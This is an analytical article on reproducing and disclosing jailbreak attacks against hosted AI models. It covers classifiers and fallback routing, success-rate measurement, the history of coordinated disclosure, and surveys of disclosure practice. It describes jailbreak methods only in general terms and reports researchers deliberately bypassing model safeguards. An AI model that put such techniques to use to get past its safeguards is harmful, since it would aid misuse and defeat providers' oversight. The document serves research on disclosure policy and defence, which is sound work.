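# Reproducibility and disclosure of jailbreak attacks on hosted commercial AI models

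## Attacks on hosted AI models, and what it means to reproduce and disclose them

A jailbreak is an input that makes an AI model produce output that its safeguards are meant to prevent, such as instructions for building a weapon. Researchers look for jailbreaks in commercial models and publish what they find, usually including how often the attack works. Many of these models are hosted, meaning they run on the computers of the company that provides them, and outsiders can reach them only through an app or an API, which lets programs send requests and receive answers. Anyone who wants to check a published attack needs the exact prompts, which would also help people who want to misuse the model. Whoever checks the attack also needs the model as it was on the day of the test, and the company may have changed it since.

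Software security has dealt with a similar problem since the late 1980s, and AI researchers have adopted many of its customs. The parallel is incomplete because nobody outside the provider can keep a copy of a hosted model. Someone who finds a flaw in an ordinary program can keep the old version and demonstrate the flaw years after the vendor has repaired it.

### What lies between a request and an answer

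A request to a hosted model passes through several components besides the language model itself. The model usually reads a system prompt first, a set of standing instructions from whoever runs the application. Providers write the system prompts for their own apps. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, a reference page for a model released in June 2026, lists the system prompt behind the company's Claude apps. A developer who calls the same model through the API can write a different one. The app and the API may also give access to different models. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in 2025, ChatGPT used a router to choose among several models (Fortune, 2025), while API customers had direct access to the "thinking" model and two smaller versions of it.

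Smaller AI systems called classifiers inspect the traffic to and from the model. An input classifier reads the request and an output classifier reads the answer. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the checks on Fable cover everything the model reads, including files and web search results, so text that the user never typed can trigger a block. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a system that judges each answer together with the conversation that led to it, because attackers disguise harmful content so that the answer looks harmless by itself. To reduce computation, the system first screens content with a classifier that needs less compute, then runs a more demanding one only on what the first has flagged.

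When a classifier flags a request, the system may refuse it or pass it to another model. Flagged biology requests to Fable 5 go to Claude Opus 5, and flagged requests about offensive hacking techniques go to Opus 4.8. Both models are less capable than Fable 5 in those fields. Anthropic's apps switch models by default and show which model wrote the answer, but API customers get a refusal unless they have configured a fallback. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes a similar system, built in early 2026, in which monitors send high-risk traffic from GPT-5.3-Codex to the older GPT-5.2. A tester's past behaviour can also affect their access. Under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a user or a whole organisation can temporarily lose access to certain models if suspicious activity exceeds a threshold.

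A test result therefore describes the whole system. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* presents Mythos 5 as having Fable 5's capabilities without the safety classifiers, so an attack that fails on Fable 5 might have been stopped by a classifier rather than the model. Testers need to record where each request ended up. Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), logs which model served each answer. UK AISI's *Fallbacks* notes that a classifier's refusal typically scores zero on a task, just as a genuine failure does.

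Such logs depend on the provider making its interventions visible. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it planned to subtly degrade the model's answers to requests that seemed aimed at developing rival frontier models. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported the outcry over this plan. Anthropic's help page now lists such requests among those that visibly fall back to another model.

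### Success rates and judges

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) defines a jailbreak attack using two prompts. Prompt P asks for something the model was trained to refuse. The attacker submits an altered version, P′, to try to get an on-topic response to P. Wei et al. sorted outcomes into refusals, on-topic responses and unclear cases. They did not grade responses for accuracy because they were interested in getting past the refusal.

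A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models. A working attack is the exact prompt or code that someone can use to run a jailbreak immediately. A description of the method leaves out that prompt or code, but a skilled reader may be able to build a working attack from it.

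Papers usually report an attack success rate, or ASR:

ASR = (test requests for which the attack obtains an answer judged harmful) ÷ (all test requests)

The judge may be a person, a fixed rule or another AI model. As a harmless example, suppose a provider has trained a model never to reveal the endings of detective novels. A tester asks for the endings of 50 novels, adding the attack to each request, and the model describes an ending in 20 cases. The ASR is 20 ÷ 50, or 40%. Then someone who has read the books finds that the model invented 8 of the endings. A judge who counts only true endings gets 12 ÷ 50, or 24%, from the same transcripts.

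Published judges differ in this way. Under the labels that Wei and colleagues used, an invented ending would count as a success because it is on topic. The grading instructions in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) are stricter. They require an answer to cover a minimum number of topics from a prepared list, and the judge also considers technical depth and whether the answer offers concrete steps. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) finds that studies seldom define their success criteria systematically, and without criteria it is impossible to determine how accurate a judge is.

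Even with agreed criteria, judges make mistakes, and simple algebra shows how much these matter. Let s be the true share of successes, t the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and f the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Then:

reported ASR = t × s + f × (1 − s)

Suppose an attack's true success rate (s) is 20% and the judge recognises 90% of successes (t). If the judge also wrongly passes 5% of failures, the measured success rate is 22%. If it wrongly passes 30% of them, the measured rate rises to 42%, though the attack is no better. The error can also favour one kind of attack over another. Some jailbreaks append nonsense characters, and *Comparison requires valid measurement* suggests that these may cause a model to hallucinate answers, which common judges mistake for successes.

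An attack's reported success rate also depends on how many attempts are allowed per request. An attack that works one time in ten on a given request will work at least once in ten independent tries about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰), so a success rate based on the best of ten tries isn't comparable to one based on a single try.

### Repeating, reproducing and replicating a test

Providers identify their models by snapshots and aliases. A snapshot is a model version that the provider promises to keep fixed, often with a date in its name. An alias is a name that the provider can point to a new version. For example, OpenAI's alias gpt-5.6 pointed to the model gpt-5.6-sol when OpenAI's *Changelog* announced it in July 2026. For some of OpenAI's cybersecurity models, an alias points to different models depending on the customer's access, so two testers could use the same name and reach different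 models.

Naming a model snapshot holds only part of a hosted system constant. In *Model IDs and versioning*, Anthropic promises that the weights, the numbers set by training, stay the same for each model ID. It does not promise this for the request router, the safety classifiers or the sampling logic, which turns the model's probabilities into words. In August 2026, Anthropic retrained Fable 5's biology classifier, which cut biology-related fallbacks to another model by about 85% in the company's own tests (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). A harmless question to Fable 5 about a lab result could therefore have been answered by Opus 5 in July and by Fable 5 in September.

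Three kinds of check are possible after publication, and a provider has a different hold over each.

- **Repeating the test** means sending the same prompts to the same snapshot, with the same settings and the same judge. A provider can make this impossible by retiring the snapshot; Anthropic has undertaken to keep Fable 5 available only until 9 June 2027 at the earliest. It can also make an exact repeat impossible without touching the snapshot, by changing a classifier. Wei and colleagues guarded against changes during their own experiment by collecting the data for each model within six days, and they reduced random variation by setting the sampling temperature, which controls randomness, to zero.
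- **Reproduction** means that other people run the authors' original prompts and code, on whatever version is still available. The provider cannot destroy those materials, but it can block the prompts or suspend the account that sends them. A low score after a block says little about whether the published figure was right. The authors can rule out reproduction themselves, by keeping the prompts private.
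- **Replication** means testing the same claim with newly made materials, and how far a provider can prevent it depends on the claim. Wei and colleagues argued that safety training covers less ground than a model's general training and so leaves gaps. Anyone can look for such gaps with fresh prompts, including in models that users download and run themselves. A claim that one attack worked on 60% of requests to one product in March has no such second life once the product has gone.

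Testing tools can also disappear. OpenAI's *Deprecations* listed a shutdown date of 30 November 2026 for the company's Evals platform, which developers used to test models.

### Three choices after a discovery

A team that has found a jailbreak can publish it immediately, tell the provider first and publish later, or keep it to itself. The second option is called coordinated disclosure, though many papers call it responsible disclosure. The team decides separately how much to publish. For example, it can release every prompt after waiting for a fix, or publish on the first day without including any prompts.

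The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which mediates between people who find software flaws and the companies that must fix them, treats the amount of detail disclosed as a scale. According to CERT/CC's *Disclosure Choices*, full disclosure typically includes working exploit code, and one perceived benefit is that other researchers can reproduce and confirm the flaw. Limited disclosure withholds the code or other technical details to slow attackers down, but it may leave too little information for anyone to confirm the flaw. For jailbreaks, the equivalent of limited disclosure is a paper that explains the method but omits the prompts.

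CERT/CC was created in response to the Morris worm, a program written by a Cornell graduate student that began spreading on 2 November 1988 through the networks that preceded today's internet. By the next day the congestion was so bad that a warning from Harvard took 26 hours to reach MIT, three miles away. Communications of the ACM's *Computer Security* describes how two scientists at the US defence research agency DARPA led the response and then recommended a permanent team. The Computer Emergency Response Team began on 14 November, and CERT/CC has coordinated the disclosure of software flaws ever since.

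For its first twelve years, CERT/CC did not disclose flaws that vendors had not fixed, according to a news story circulated on the Information Security News mailing list. On 9 October 2000, Hernan (2000) announced in *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* that it would publish every reported flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed, with exceptions for cases such as active exploitation. It still declined to publish exploits, as Government Technology reported at the time. The 45 days were an embargo, a limited period of secrecy that gives the vendor time to fix the flaw and ends even if the vendor has done nothing. The rule remains in force, and CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* defends it partly on the practical ground that finders who see no qualified route to publication often feel they have to go public to make the vendor act.

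Microsoft replaced the term "responsible disclosure" with "coordinated vulnerability disclosure" in *Announcing Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (July 2010), hoping to avoid further dispute with advocates of full disclosure. The practice changed little. The finder reports privately to the vendor or to a coordinator such as CERT/CC, and the vendor gets a chance to offer a tested fix before the details are published. An international standard, ISO 29147, now covers the process. In *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild*, Lent, Galinkin and colleagues (2025) apply the practice to research on language models and add that posting a paper in an open-access venue counts as public disclosure. By that standard, a team that uploads a preprint before writing to the provider has already disclosed the attack publicly.

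Hosted models fit this scheme well in one respect. CERT/CC's *Why We Wrote This Guide* observes that companies that run software as an online service can often fix it quickly for most customers, whereas traditional vendors have to wait for customers to install a patch. The scheme fits less well when a weakness belongs to a technique rather than a product. CERT/CC once issued a notice about a flaw common to all classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model's weights, and could not say who should fix it. A universal jailbreak that works on several companies' models raises a similar difficulty, since a fix by one provider leaves the others exposed.

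### An invented case

Suppose a university team finds a jailbreak in March. It sends 200 harmful test requests to a named model snapshot, its judge counts 120 successes, and the team reports an attack success rate (ASR) of 60%. The team then sends its prompts to the provider, following coordinated disclosure practice. Within two weeks the provider retrains its input classifier but leaves the snapshot's name and weights unchanged.

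In June a conference reviewer obtains the prompts in confidence, runs them against the same snapshot and gets 4 successes out of 200, or 2%. The provider's fix would explain the drop, but so would a lenient judge in the original study, a mistake in the team's code, or a difference in access between the team's account and the reviewer's. The reviewer cannot tell from outside which explanation is correct. The team can share its saved transcripts so the reviewer can check each of the judge's verdicts, but transcripts do not prove which system produced them or whether the team left out runs that went badly.

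If the team had delayed its report until the review ended, the reviewer might have confirmed the 60% figure. The jailbreak would also have kept working during those three months for anyone else who found it.

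## The arguments for publishing and for withholding working attacks

In the invented case, publishing the prompts helps both reviewers and attackers, and so does delaying the report. Computer security specialists have argued about this trade-off for decades. Much of their reasoning applies to hosted models, but some of their strongest arguments depend on conditions that hosted models do not meet.

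### When disclosure helps security

Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, began with two slogans that contradict each other. Programmers say there is no security through obscurity, meaning that a system becomes safer when many people can inspect it. A slogan from the Second World War warned that loose lips sink ships. Swire concluded that each is right in some circumstances, depending on how much a disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. This gives four cases:

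| | Little help to defenders | Much help to defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Little help to attackers | Public domain | Open source |
| Much help to attackers | Military | Information sharing |

In the open source case, attackers learn little and defenders get their systems inspected for free, so openness is the better policy. In the military case, the enemy learns where the defences are and the defenders learn nothing new. Disclosing information that is already public makes little difference to either side. A working jailbreak usually belongs to the information sharing case. An attacker can use it immediately and the provider can use it to build a defence, so sharing it does the most good if it reaches only defenders.

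Swire argued that secrecy protects best against a first attack and loses value when attackers can probe a defence easily and repeatedly, as they can with firewalls and mass-market software. Attackers can probe hosted models in the same way, because anyone with an account can send a request, read the reply and try again. A weakness that one team found in an afternoon may not stay hidden even if that team says nothing. Shostack + Friends' *Swire on Disclosure* (2004), a comment on a draft of Swire's article, drew attention to its variable for how much an attacker learns from each attack. A provider can reduce how much attackers learn by giving the same uninformative refusal every time and suspending accounts that probe.

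According to Swire, disclosure helps defenders more when a system has many independent users, when nobody can inform defenders without also informing attackers, and when no authority can ensure that defences are installed. Ordinary software often fits that description. A hosted model also has many users, but they have nothing to install. The researcher can write to the provider privately, and the provider can change the defence for every customer. For an attack on one company's model, Swire's framework therefore favours telling the provider quickly over publishing the attack or staying silent, because attackers can easily probe the model and the provider is the only defender who needs to know.

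### What publication gains

Granick (2005), in *The Price of Restricting Vulnerability Publications*, argued for releasing working code that exploits a software flaw. Defenders can use it to test whether a patch works, write signatures that let intrusion detectors recognise the attack, and adjust their firewalls. Few outsiders can do anything comparable for a hosted model, because only the provider can retrain it or its classifiers. Still, if the prompts went only to the provider, businesses that can add their own filters to products built on the model would be worse off, as would academics who need attacks to test the defences they design.

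Publishing attacks does not guarantee better defences. In *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe training on known attacks as one of the field's ad hoc methods and note that the original evaluations of some defences overestimated their robustness. A defence can score well on a public collection of prompts because its designers trained it on similar ones.

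Publication also lets outsiders check the claims, since they need the prompts to rerun a test. They have reason to check, because Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, found problems at each stage of testing attacks and defences, from the choice of test requests to the judging of answers. These problems include small datasets and inconsistent methods, and can at times make a fair comparison impossible.

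However, authors can have an attack checked without publishing the prompts, by giving them in confidence to a reviewer or a government institute. Granick objected to similar restricted disclosure in software, on the grounds that every business wants to be admitted, nobody has a principled way to choose among them, and leaks are inevitable. The objection is weaker for a handful of reviewers than for an industry. But readers may doubt the reviewers' independence if the authors or the provider choose them.

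Even providers can have trouble confirming a report. *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* (Brown and Jaycox, 2024) reports that Google's staff sometimes could not reproduce a problem even from a clear report with a video. They could not tell whether they were doing something wrong, the report was mistaken, or the behaviour appeared only about once in a hundred tries. In the last case, a tester who makes 100 independent attempts still has a 37% chance of missing it (0.99¹⁰⁰), and needs about 300 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it. The provider therefore needs the exact prompts and settings, which a private report can contain.

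Another argument for publication is that it forces providers to act. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models a public body that gives a vendor a protected period before disclosing a flaw, and a vendor that decides when to release a patch. The vendor pays for the patch but bears only part of its customers' losses, so it typically releases the patch later than is best for society. The public body can speed up the vendor by shortening the protected period. The incentive problem may be worse for jailbreaks, because the victims of a misused model may not be the provider's customers.

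However, the model assumes that the vendor can produce a patch with enough effort. If the provider cannot fix a jailbreak in time, publishing at the deadline gives attackers the jailbreak and has no benefit. Researchers can also apply pressure without releasing prompts, by publishing the success rate and the date of their report. That pressure is weaker because a provider can more easily dismiss a claim that outsiders cannot test.

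The argument that publication warns users is weaker for jailbreaks than for software flaws. Software users can respond to a warning by installing a patch or switching off the faulty feature. Brown and Jaycox observed that a jailbreak typically affects only the session of the person who runs it, so the danger is mostly to other people, who can do little with a warning. Businesses choosing a model and governments deciding how to regulate one can act on a warning without seeing the prompts, but they need to know how often the safeguards fail and for what kinds of request.

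### What attackers gain

Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue against posting a powerful jailbreak openly because people could use it to collect dangerous information before the provider patches it. Those people would still have the information after the patch.

The usual reply is that attackers may already know about a flaw. Granick pointed out that an attacker who finds one has good reason to keep quiet, since it is valuable only while defenders are unaware of it. Evidence about jailbreaks gives this reply some support. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking. Research by one of the two also found universal jailbreaks by combining simple techniques that were already public, which a determined attacker could do without waiting for a paper.

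*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2019) presents a framework for judging whether a publication is more useful for misuse or for protection against it. Two of the factors are whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether the publication gives them enough to act on. Someone who cannot design a jailbreak can still paste a published prompt into a chat window, but may be unable to use a description of the method. An experienced attacker gains less from the prompt and may gain more from the description.

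Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, gives names to these differences. An information hazard is a risk that arises when true information spreads and causes harm or enables someone to cause it. Three of Bostrom's types apply to attack papers:

- A **data hazard** comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. The exact text of a jailbreak is data of this kind.
- An **idea hazard** comes from a general idea, even without the details. A description of a jailbreak method belongs here.
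- An **attention hazard** comes from pointing out something especially potent, even if it is already public. Attackers have many possible methods to search through, and a ranking saves them time.

Withholding the prompts addresses the data hazard but not the other two. An attacker can learn which method to try first from a paper that compares ten known methods by attack success rate, even if it prints no prompts. Secrecy also has risks. Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, because an adversary who notices the concealment may infer that the idea is valuable.

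### A hypothetical calculation

Some arithmetic shows how these considerations interact. All the figures are invented.

Suppose a researcher finds a jailbreak that a few attackers already know. If the researcher says nothing, attackers use it once a day for 180 days, until the provider retires the model. If the researcher publishes the working attack, attackers use it ten times a day until the provider fixes it T days later.

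Uses if the attack stays secret = 1 × 180 = 180

Uses if the researcher publishes = 10 × T

If a published attack is used 10 times a day until it is fixed, and a secret one 180 times in total, publication reduces misuse only if the fix comes in fewer than 18 days. A fix after 10 days means 100 uses, 80 fewer than under secrecy. A fix after 30 days means 300 uses, 120 more than under secrecy.

The effect of publishing on misuse depends heavily on how many attackers already know the jailbreak. If nobody else has found it, nobody will misuse it while it stays secret, so publishing cannot reduce misuse, however quickly the provider fixes it. A researcher usually cannot tell whether others have found it. The provider may have a better idea, because it can search whatever request logs it has kept.

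Under coordinated disclosure, a researcher reports a jailbreak privately and publishes it after the provider fixes it. If the fix takes 30 days and attackers use the jailbreak once a day, they use it 30 times before the fix, and publishing afterward adds no further uses. If immediate publication raised use to ten times a day, it would result in fewer uses only if the provider fixed the jailbreak in under 3 days. In general, immediate publication reduces total use only if it speeds up the fix by a larger factor than it increases daily use.

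The provider might also ignore the private report. Suppose the researcher sets a 45-day embargo, the length of CERT/CC's, and suppose publication always forces a fix within 10 days:

| | Provider fixes the jailbreak in 30 days | Provider ignores the private report |
|---|---|---|
| Publish immediately | 100 uses | 100 uses |
| Publish after 45 days | 30 uses | 45 + 100 = 145 uses |

The embargo prevents 70 harmful uses if the provider acts and adds 45 if it does not. On these figures, it reduces expected misuse when the chance that the provider acts is above 45 ÷ 115, or about 39%. Two people who both want to minimise misuse will therefore disagree about the embargo if one expects providers to ignore reports and the other expects them to respond quickly.

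The calculation assumes that a fix stops the attack completely. If 5% of attempts still succeed after the fix and attackers keep trying ten times a day until day 180, publication leads to 10 × T + 0.5 × (180 − T) uses, and the provider has about nine and a half days to fix the attack rather than 18. If 10% still succeed, publication never reduces misuse, because even an immediate fix leaves one successful use a day, the same as secrecy.

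It also covers only one model. Suppose the jailbreak works equally well on a second company's model, with the same rates of use. After publication, the first company fixes it in 10 days and the second in 30, which allows 100 uses of the first model and 300 of the second. That total of 400 exceeds the 360 uses that would have occurred under secrecy, so publication increases total misuse even though it reduces misuse of the first model.

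What defenders learn can shift the result the other way. If other companies use the published prompts to block related jailbreaks and so prevent 90 uses, the 18 days become 27. Only what defenders would not have learned from a private report counts, and attackers can also use the same prompts to devise variants.

Finally, the calculation treats every use as equally harmful. One answer to a group able to build a weapon could do more harm than thousands of answers to curious people. A severity scale published by Anthropic in 2026 is meant to capture this difference for cyberattacks. Publication probably changes the mix of users as well as their number, since people who only want to see whether a jailbreak works are unlikely to have it before it is published.

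### Whether a provider can fix a jailbreak

Software disclosure customs developed around patches, which Granick described as working poorly. Customers have to find and install them, and many do so late or never. Attackers can study a patch to discover the flaw it repairs, so keeping the flaw secret is of little use once the patch is out.

Unlike a software patch, a fix to a hosted model requires no installation by users and gives attackers no patch to take apart. Attackers can only send more requests and observe what has changed. Keeping an attack secret can therefore remain useful after the fix, especially if the fix is partial or the same attack works on another company's model. The argument that publishing after a software patch gives little away does not automatically apply to hosted models.

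But the fix itself may be worse than a software patch, which typically corrects the faulty code. When a provider retrains a classifier on a reported jailbreak, the classifier learns to recognise similar requests, but the model behind it would still answer them. Rando, Zhang and colleagues see little hope of a principled defence, because nobody has formally defined harmful output and attackers can write almost anything. They say that no existing approach, including external classifiers, gives a system whose security anyone can quantify in a well-defined way.

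Before jailbreaks became a research topic, Shevlane and Dafoe argued that disclosing software flaws often favours defenders, but that AI researchers cannot assume the same of publishing their own work. Their examples included fake text and synthetic voices, which exploit people's trust, something no company can patch. Jailbreaks fall somewhere between software flaws and these cases, because a company can change the system they exploit but may not be able to remove the weakness.

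Google has used the difficulty of fixing jailbreaks to justify excluding them from its bug bounty. Brown and Jaycox wrote that any model may have infinitely many possible jailbreaks and that "fully mitigating them may be completely infeasible". Google kept the exclusion when it launched a dedicated AI bounty in October 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote Google's stated reason, that fixing such issues "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", and dispute it. They argue that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, and that some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples.

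Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a fix. Google's claim is most plausible if a fix means making a model immune to jailbreaks, whereas Barton-Cooper and Gleave mean blocking the reported jailbreak and its close variants. Both claims can be true. Under the narrower meaning, Google's reason does not justify turning reports away, since a company can block a reported attack while it works on the larger problem.

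How much such a block helps depends on how easily attackers can find another jailbreak. The research that Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite partly weakens their argument. If simple combinations of public techniques produce hundreds of universal jailbreaks in one model, blocking a single jailbreak will barely slow a persistent attacker. Blocking a whole class could slow the attacker considerably, but only if the class covers most of the alternatives.

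Software security has also improved without eliminating every flaw that attackers exploit. In a buffer overflow, a program writes more data than the memory set aside for it can hold, and an attacker can use the excess to take control. Programmers still make this mistake, but it is harder to exploit now that operating systems place data at unpredictable addresses and compilers add checks that detect overwritten memory. A classifier that makes jailbreaks slower and more expensive to find could be similarly useful, although a defender cannot show in advance how much protection it gives.

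### Whether another jailbreak paper is worth writing

*Do not write that jailbreak paper* (Rando, 2025), an essay for the machine-learning conference ICLR, argues that most jailbreak papers no longer contain knowledge worth weighing against the risk, although the debate so far assumes they do. It compares the field to ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark on which researchers competed for higher scores. Early jailbreak papers showed that refusal training fails when attackers manipulate the input, and later ones introduced new kinds of attack, such as automated searches for text that defeats several models. Many recent papers take a known weakness, vary the method and report a success rate a few percentage points higher.

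Rando offers the history of buffer overflows as a counterexample. According to *Do not write that jailbreak paper*, researchers did not write hundreds of papers on further overflows after an article made the technique famous. The important contributions were new ways of exploiting the flaw and new defences against it. Rando wants jailbreak papers to meet a similar standard, for instance by breaking a defence that its designers claim is robust or by examining a new type of system. Showing that a slightly altered attack gets past a patch adds little, because researchers already know that "patches do not fix the underlying vulnerabilities".

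A later version on ICLR Blogposts includes replies from colleagues. The best is that incremental work is valuable because it brings people into the field and builds knowledge that may eventually lead to a breakthrough. Rando largely agrees, but thinks the same people would usually achieve more on other problems. Another is that systems are becoming more robust in practice. Rando accepts this too, and attributes most of the gain to closed systems with many components, which also make it harder for outsiders to evaluate what has improved.

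The defense of incremental work is a better argument for doing the research than for releasing the prompts. A student can learn the field by attacking a model, reporting the result to the provider and publishing only a description. A minor variant of an attack can also help the provider whose product it breaks, even if it teaches other researchers nothing, but a private report is enough for that.

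Rando's distinction affects how much withholding the prompts weakens a paper. Other researchers can test a claim about a new kind of weakness with their own prompts, but they need the original prompts to test a claim that one attack beats another by five percentage points on a particular product. So the papers that contribute least by Rando's standard are often the ones that readers cannot check without the working attack.

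### Fix times and the protection from withholding

The debate depends partly on how quickly providers fix what researchers report, which has to be measured. A company that can act quickly may still choose not to. In the first year of Google's AI bounty, about one in six of more than 140 reports led a product team to make a change, but jailbreaks were outside the programme, so the figure is weak evidence about them. Researchers can measure the delay by resending the same prompts at intervals after a report. They also need to send close variants, because a narrow block on the original wording would otherwise look like a fix.

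The other is how much protection withholding the prompt gives. In the hypothetical calculation, suppose a paper that only describes the jailbreak leads to two uses a day instead of ten. The provider then has 90 days, rather than 18, to fix it before publication increases misuse. If one reader rebuilds the prompt within a day and posts it, withholding has delayed its release by a day at most. Researchers have rebuilt working attacks from published papers, so the protection is at best partial. It probably also varies with the method, because an attack that depends on one simple idea is easy to rebuild from a sentence, but one that took weeks of trial and error may be harder.

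## Surveys of attack papers and of conference rules

Several research teams have read large numbers of security papers and recorded what the authors wrote about disclosure, ethics and released materials. Others have read conferences' submission rules. Their figures come from related work, such as software security and attacks on older language models, and none of these teams counted disclosure across jailbreak papers specifically.

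### How often authors report telling the vendor

The largest survey, *Ethics in Computer Security Research* (Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025), covers computer security as a whole. It reviewed all 1,154 papers from the 2024 editions of four leading conferences: ACM CCS, IEEE S&P, NDSS and USENIX Security. It found that 257 (22%) mention disclosing vulnerabilities and 839 do not discuss ethics. More than one person coded each of the first 460 papers. One person coded each of the rest, and the lead author checked a random tenth of the total.

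Many authors had nothing to disclose, so the 22% is not a disclosure rate. Most of the papers without an ethics discussion offered proofs, system designs or detection methods and reported no specific vulnerability. Koch, Hartung and colleagues, in *On the Mismatch of Disclosure Practices in Security and Privacy Research*, came closer to a rate by selecting papers whose authors had searched for flaws. Of 23 such security papers from 2018 to 2025, 16 reported disclosure to every affected party, one to some of them, and six to none. Two of the six gave a reason. In one case, newer versions of the software had already fixed the flaws, and in the other, a blockchain's anonymity left nobody to contact.

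The figure of 16 out of 23 is only a rough guide. The sample is small, and Koch and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for keywords, then picked papers at random from groups of conferences with similar rules. They also examined 19 privacy papers, on subjects such as websites that ignore consent laws. Only four reported telling everyone responsible, and 12 mentioned no disclosure. Privacy and security researchers publish at many of the same conferences but seem to follow different customs. Koch and colleagues suggest this is because security researchers assume that someone will exploit any unfixed flaw, while a breach of privacy law does not always harm anyone.

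Research on language models has departed further from the security field's custom of notifying vendors. Lent and colleagues coded 80 peer-reviewed papers from 2019 to 2024, all from the ACL Anthology, the main archive of computational linguistics papers, and found none that declared a disclosure. They checked the sections where authors usually mention contact with a vendor, then searched the full text for words such as "disclose" and "contact".

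That result is weak evidence about jailbreaks. The search terms paired "security" with words for other attacks, such as "backdoor" (a hidden trigger planted during training) and "inversion" (recovering private text from a model's internal data). Many of the papers attacked older downloadable models, such as Google's BERT, or models that the researchers had trained themselves, which had no vendor to notify. Lent and colleagues also excluded preprints, and both of the examples they name are jailbreak papers. Still, the few papers in the sample that dealt with newer proprietary models did not make clear whether the authors had told the company.

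The closest evidence on jailbreaks comes from research on hacking agents, which are programs that use a language model to choose and carry out attacks on computer systems. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2026) coded 54 papers on such agents, dated 2023 to 2026. Models often refuse this kind of work, and in nine of the papers the researchers deliberately bypassed the safeguards. None of the nine mentions reporting the bypass to the model's provider. In the one paper that found new software vulnerabilities, the researchers did report them to the vendors, and in three others they told a provider about dangerous capabilities they had observed.

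Happe and Cito infer that researchers see a bypass as a by-product of the experiment and don't consider it worth reporting. Nine papers are too few to establish this. If a quarter of all such papers reported their bypasses, there would still be about a 7.5% chance (0.75⁹) that none of nine randomly chosen papers did. Some of the bypasses may also have been familiar, since the earliest papers in the field used prompts to suppress refusals. A provider would have learned little from another report of a familiar bypass.

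### Why silence proves little

Authors may have disclosed an attack even if their paper does not mention it. They may have written to the provider after finishing the text, or left the disclosure out because no rule required it. Coders can also miss a statement in the paper. For example, Sri Ramulu and colleagues found some discussion of ethics in 27% of the 2024 papers at the four conferences. Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues, in *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, searched papers from the same conferences and year for ethics-related keywords and got 22%.

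Koch and colleagues grant that some authors may have disclosed without saying so, but consider it unlikely because other privacy papers do report disclosure. This argument is weak, since authors who report disclosure may differ from those who don't mention it. Happe and Cito are more careful and treat a missing statement as a gap in reporting, without accusing anyone of failing to disclose. A survey team would have to ask the authors or the providers to find out whether disclosure took place.

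None of the 23 security papers describes any step to make sure that the vendor fixed the flaw, other than reporting it.

### What authors release

Lent and colleagues found that 36% of the 80 papers they surveyed had no usable code. This figure includes papers with broken links or empty repositories as well as papers that offered no code.

Happe and Cito recorded whether papers released their prompts as well as their code. Of the 54 papers, 21 released the source code and six more printed offensive prompts without releasing the full code. The other 27 released neither, but only four of those cited security as the reason or limited access to approved users. The remaining 23 did not mention availability. Counting all 27 as deliberate decisions to limit harm would therefore greatly overstate how common such decisions were.

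Authors who released their materials were more likely than those who did not to acknowledge that attackers could misuse the work (70% against 44%). They were also more likely to offer a countermeasure, even if only general advice on securing a network (41% against 26%). Of the 54 papers, 31 acknowledged the risk of misuse and eight took a concrete step against it, such as restricting access or describing defences specific to AI attackers.

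Peer review might make authors more careful. Happe and Cito compared 35 peer-reviewed papers found through the Scopus index with 19 preprints found by following citations to two early papers.

| | Peer-reviewed papers (35) | Preprints (19) |
|---|---|---|
| Released code or prompts | 40% | 68% |
| Restricted release for security reasons | 0 papers | 4 papers |
| Bypassed safeguards or chose a less guarded model | 23% | 21% |

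The preprints also discussed ethics about 1.5 times as often. None of the differences is statistically significant, so the comparison does not show that preprints are better, but it gives no sign that peer review helped either. Happe first coded the papers alone. Two language models then coded them again from the same instructions, and both authors reviewed every disagreement.

### Whether readers can identify the model

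Published prompts are of limited use to a reader who does not know which model the authors tested. In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) looked for this problem and eight other pitfalls in 72 papers on language models and security. The papers came from eight leading security and software engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024. Slightly more than half studied the security or safety of the models themselves, and the rest used models for tasks such as finding bugs.

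Two reviewers judged each paper separately and then discussed their differences. Their agreement was moderate, with an average kappa of 0.55, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. They found at least one pitfall in every paper. The papers' authors had discussed only 15.7% of these pitfalls.

Evertz and colleagues call it "model ambiguity" when a paper does not identify a model precisely enough for someone else to use the same one, for example by naming GPT-4 without giving the snapshot. This was the most common pitfall. It affected 53 papers (74%) throughout and another nine in part, and none of them acknowledged it. The figure includes papers that omit the exact version or degree of compression of a downloadable model, so it is not specific to hosted models.

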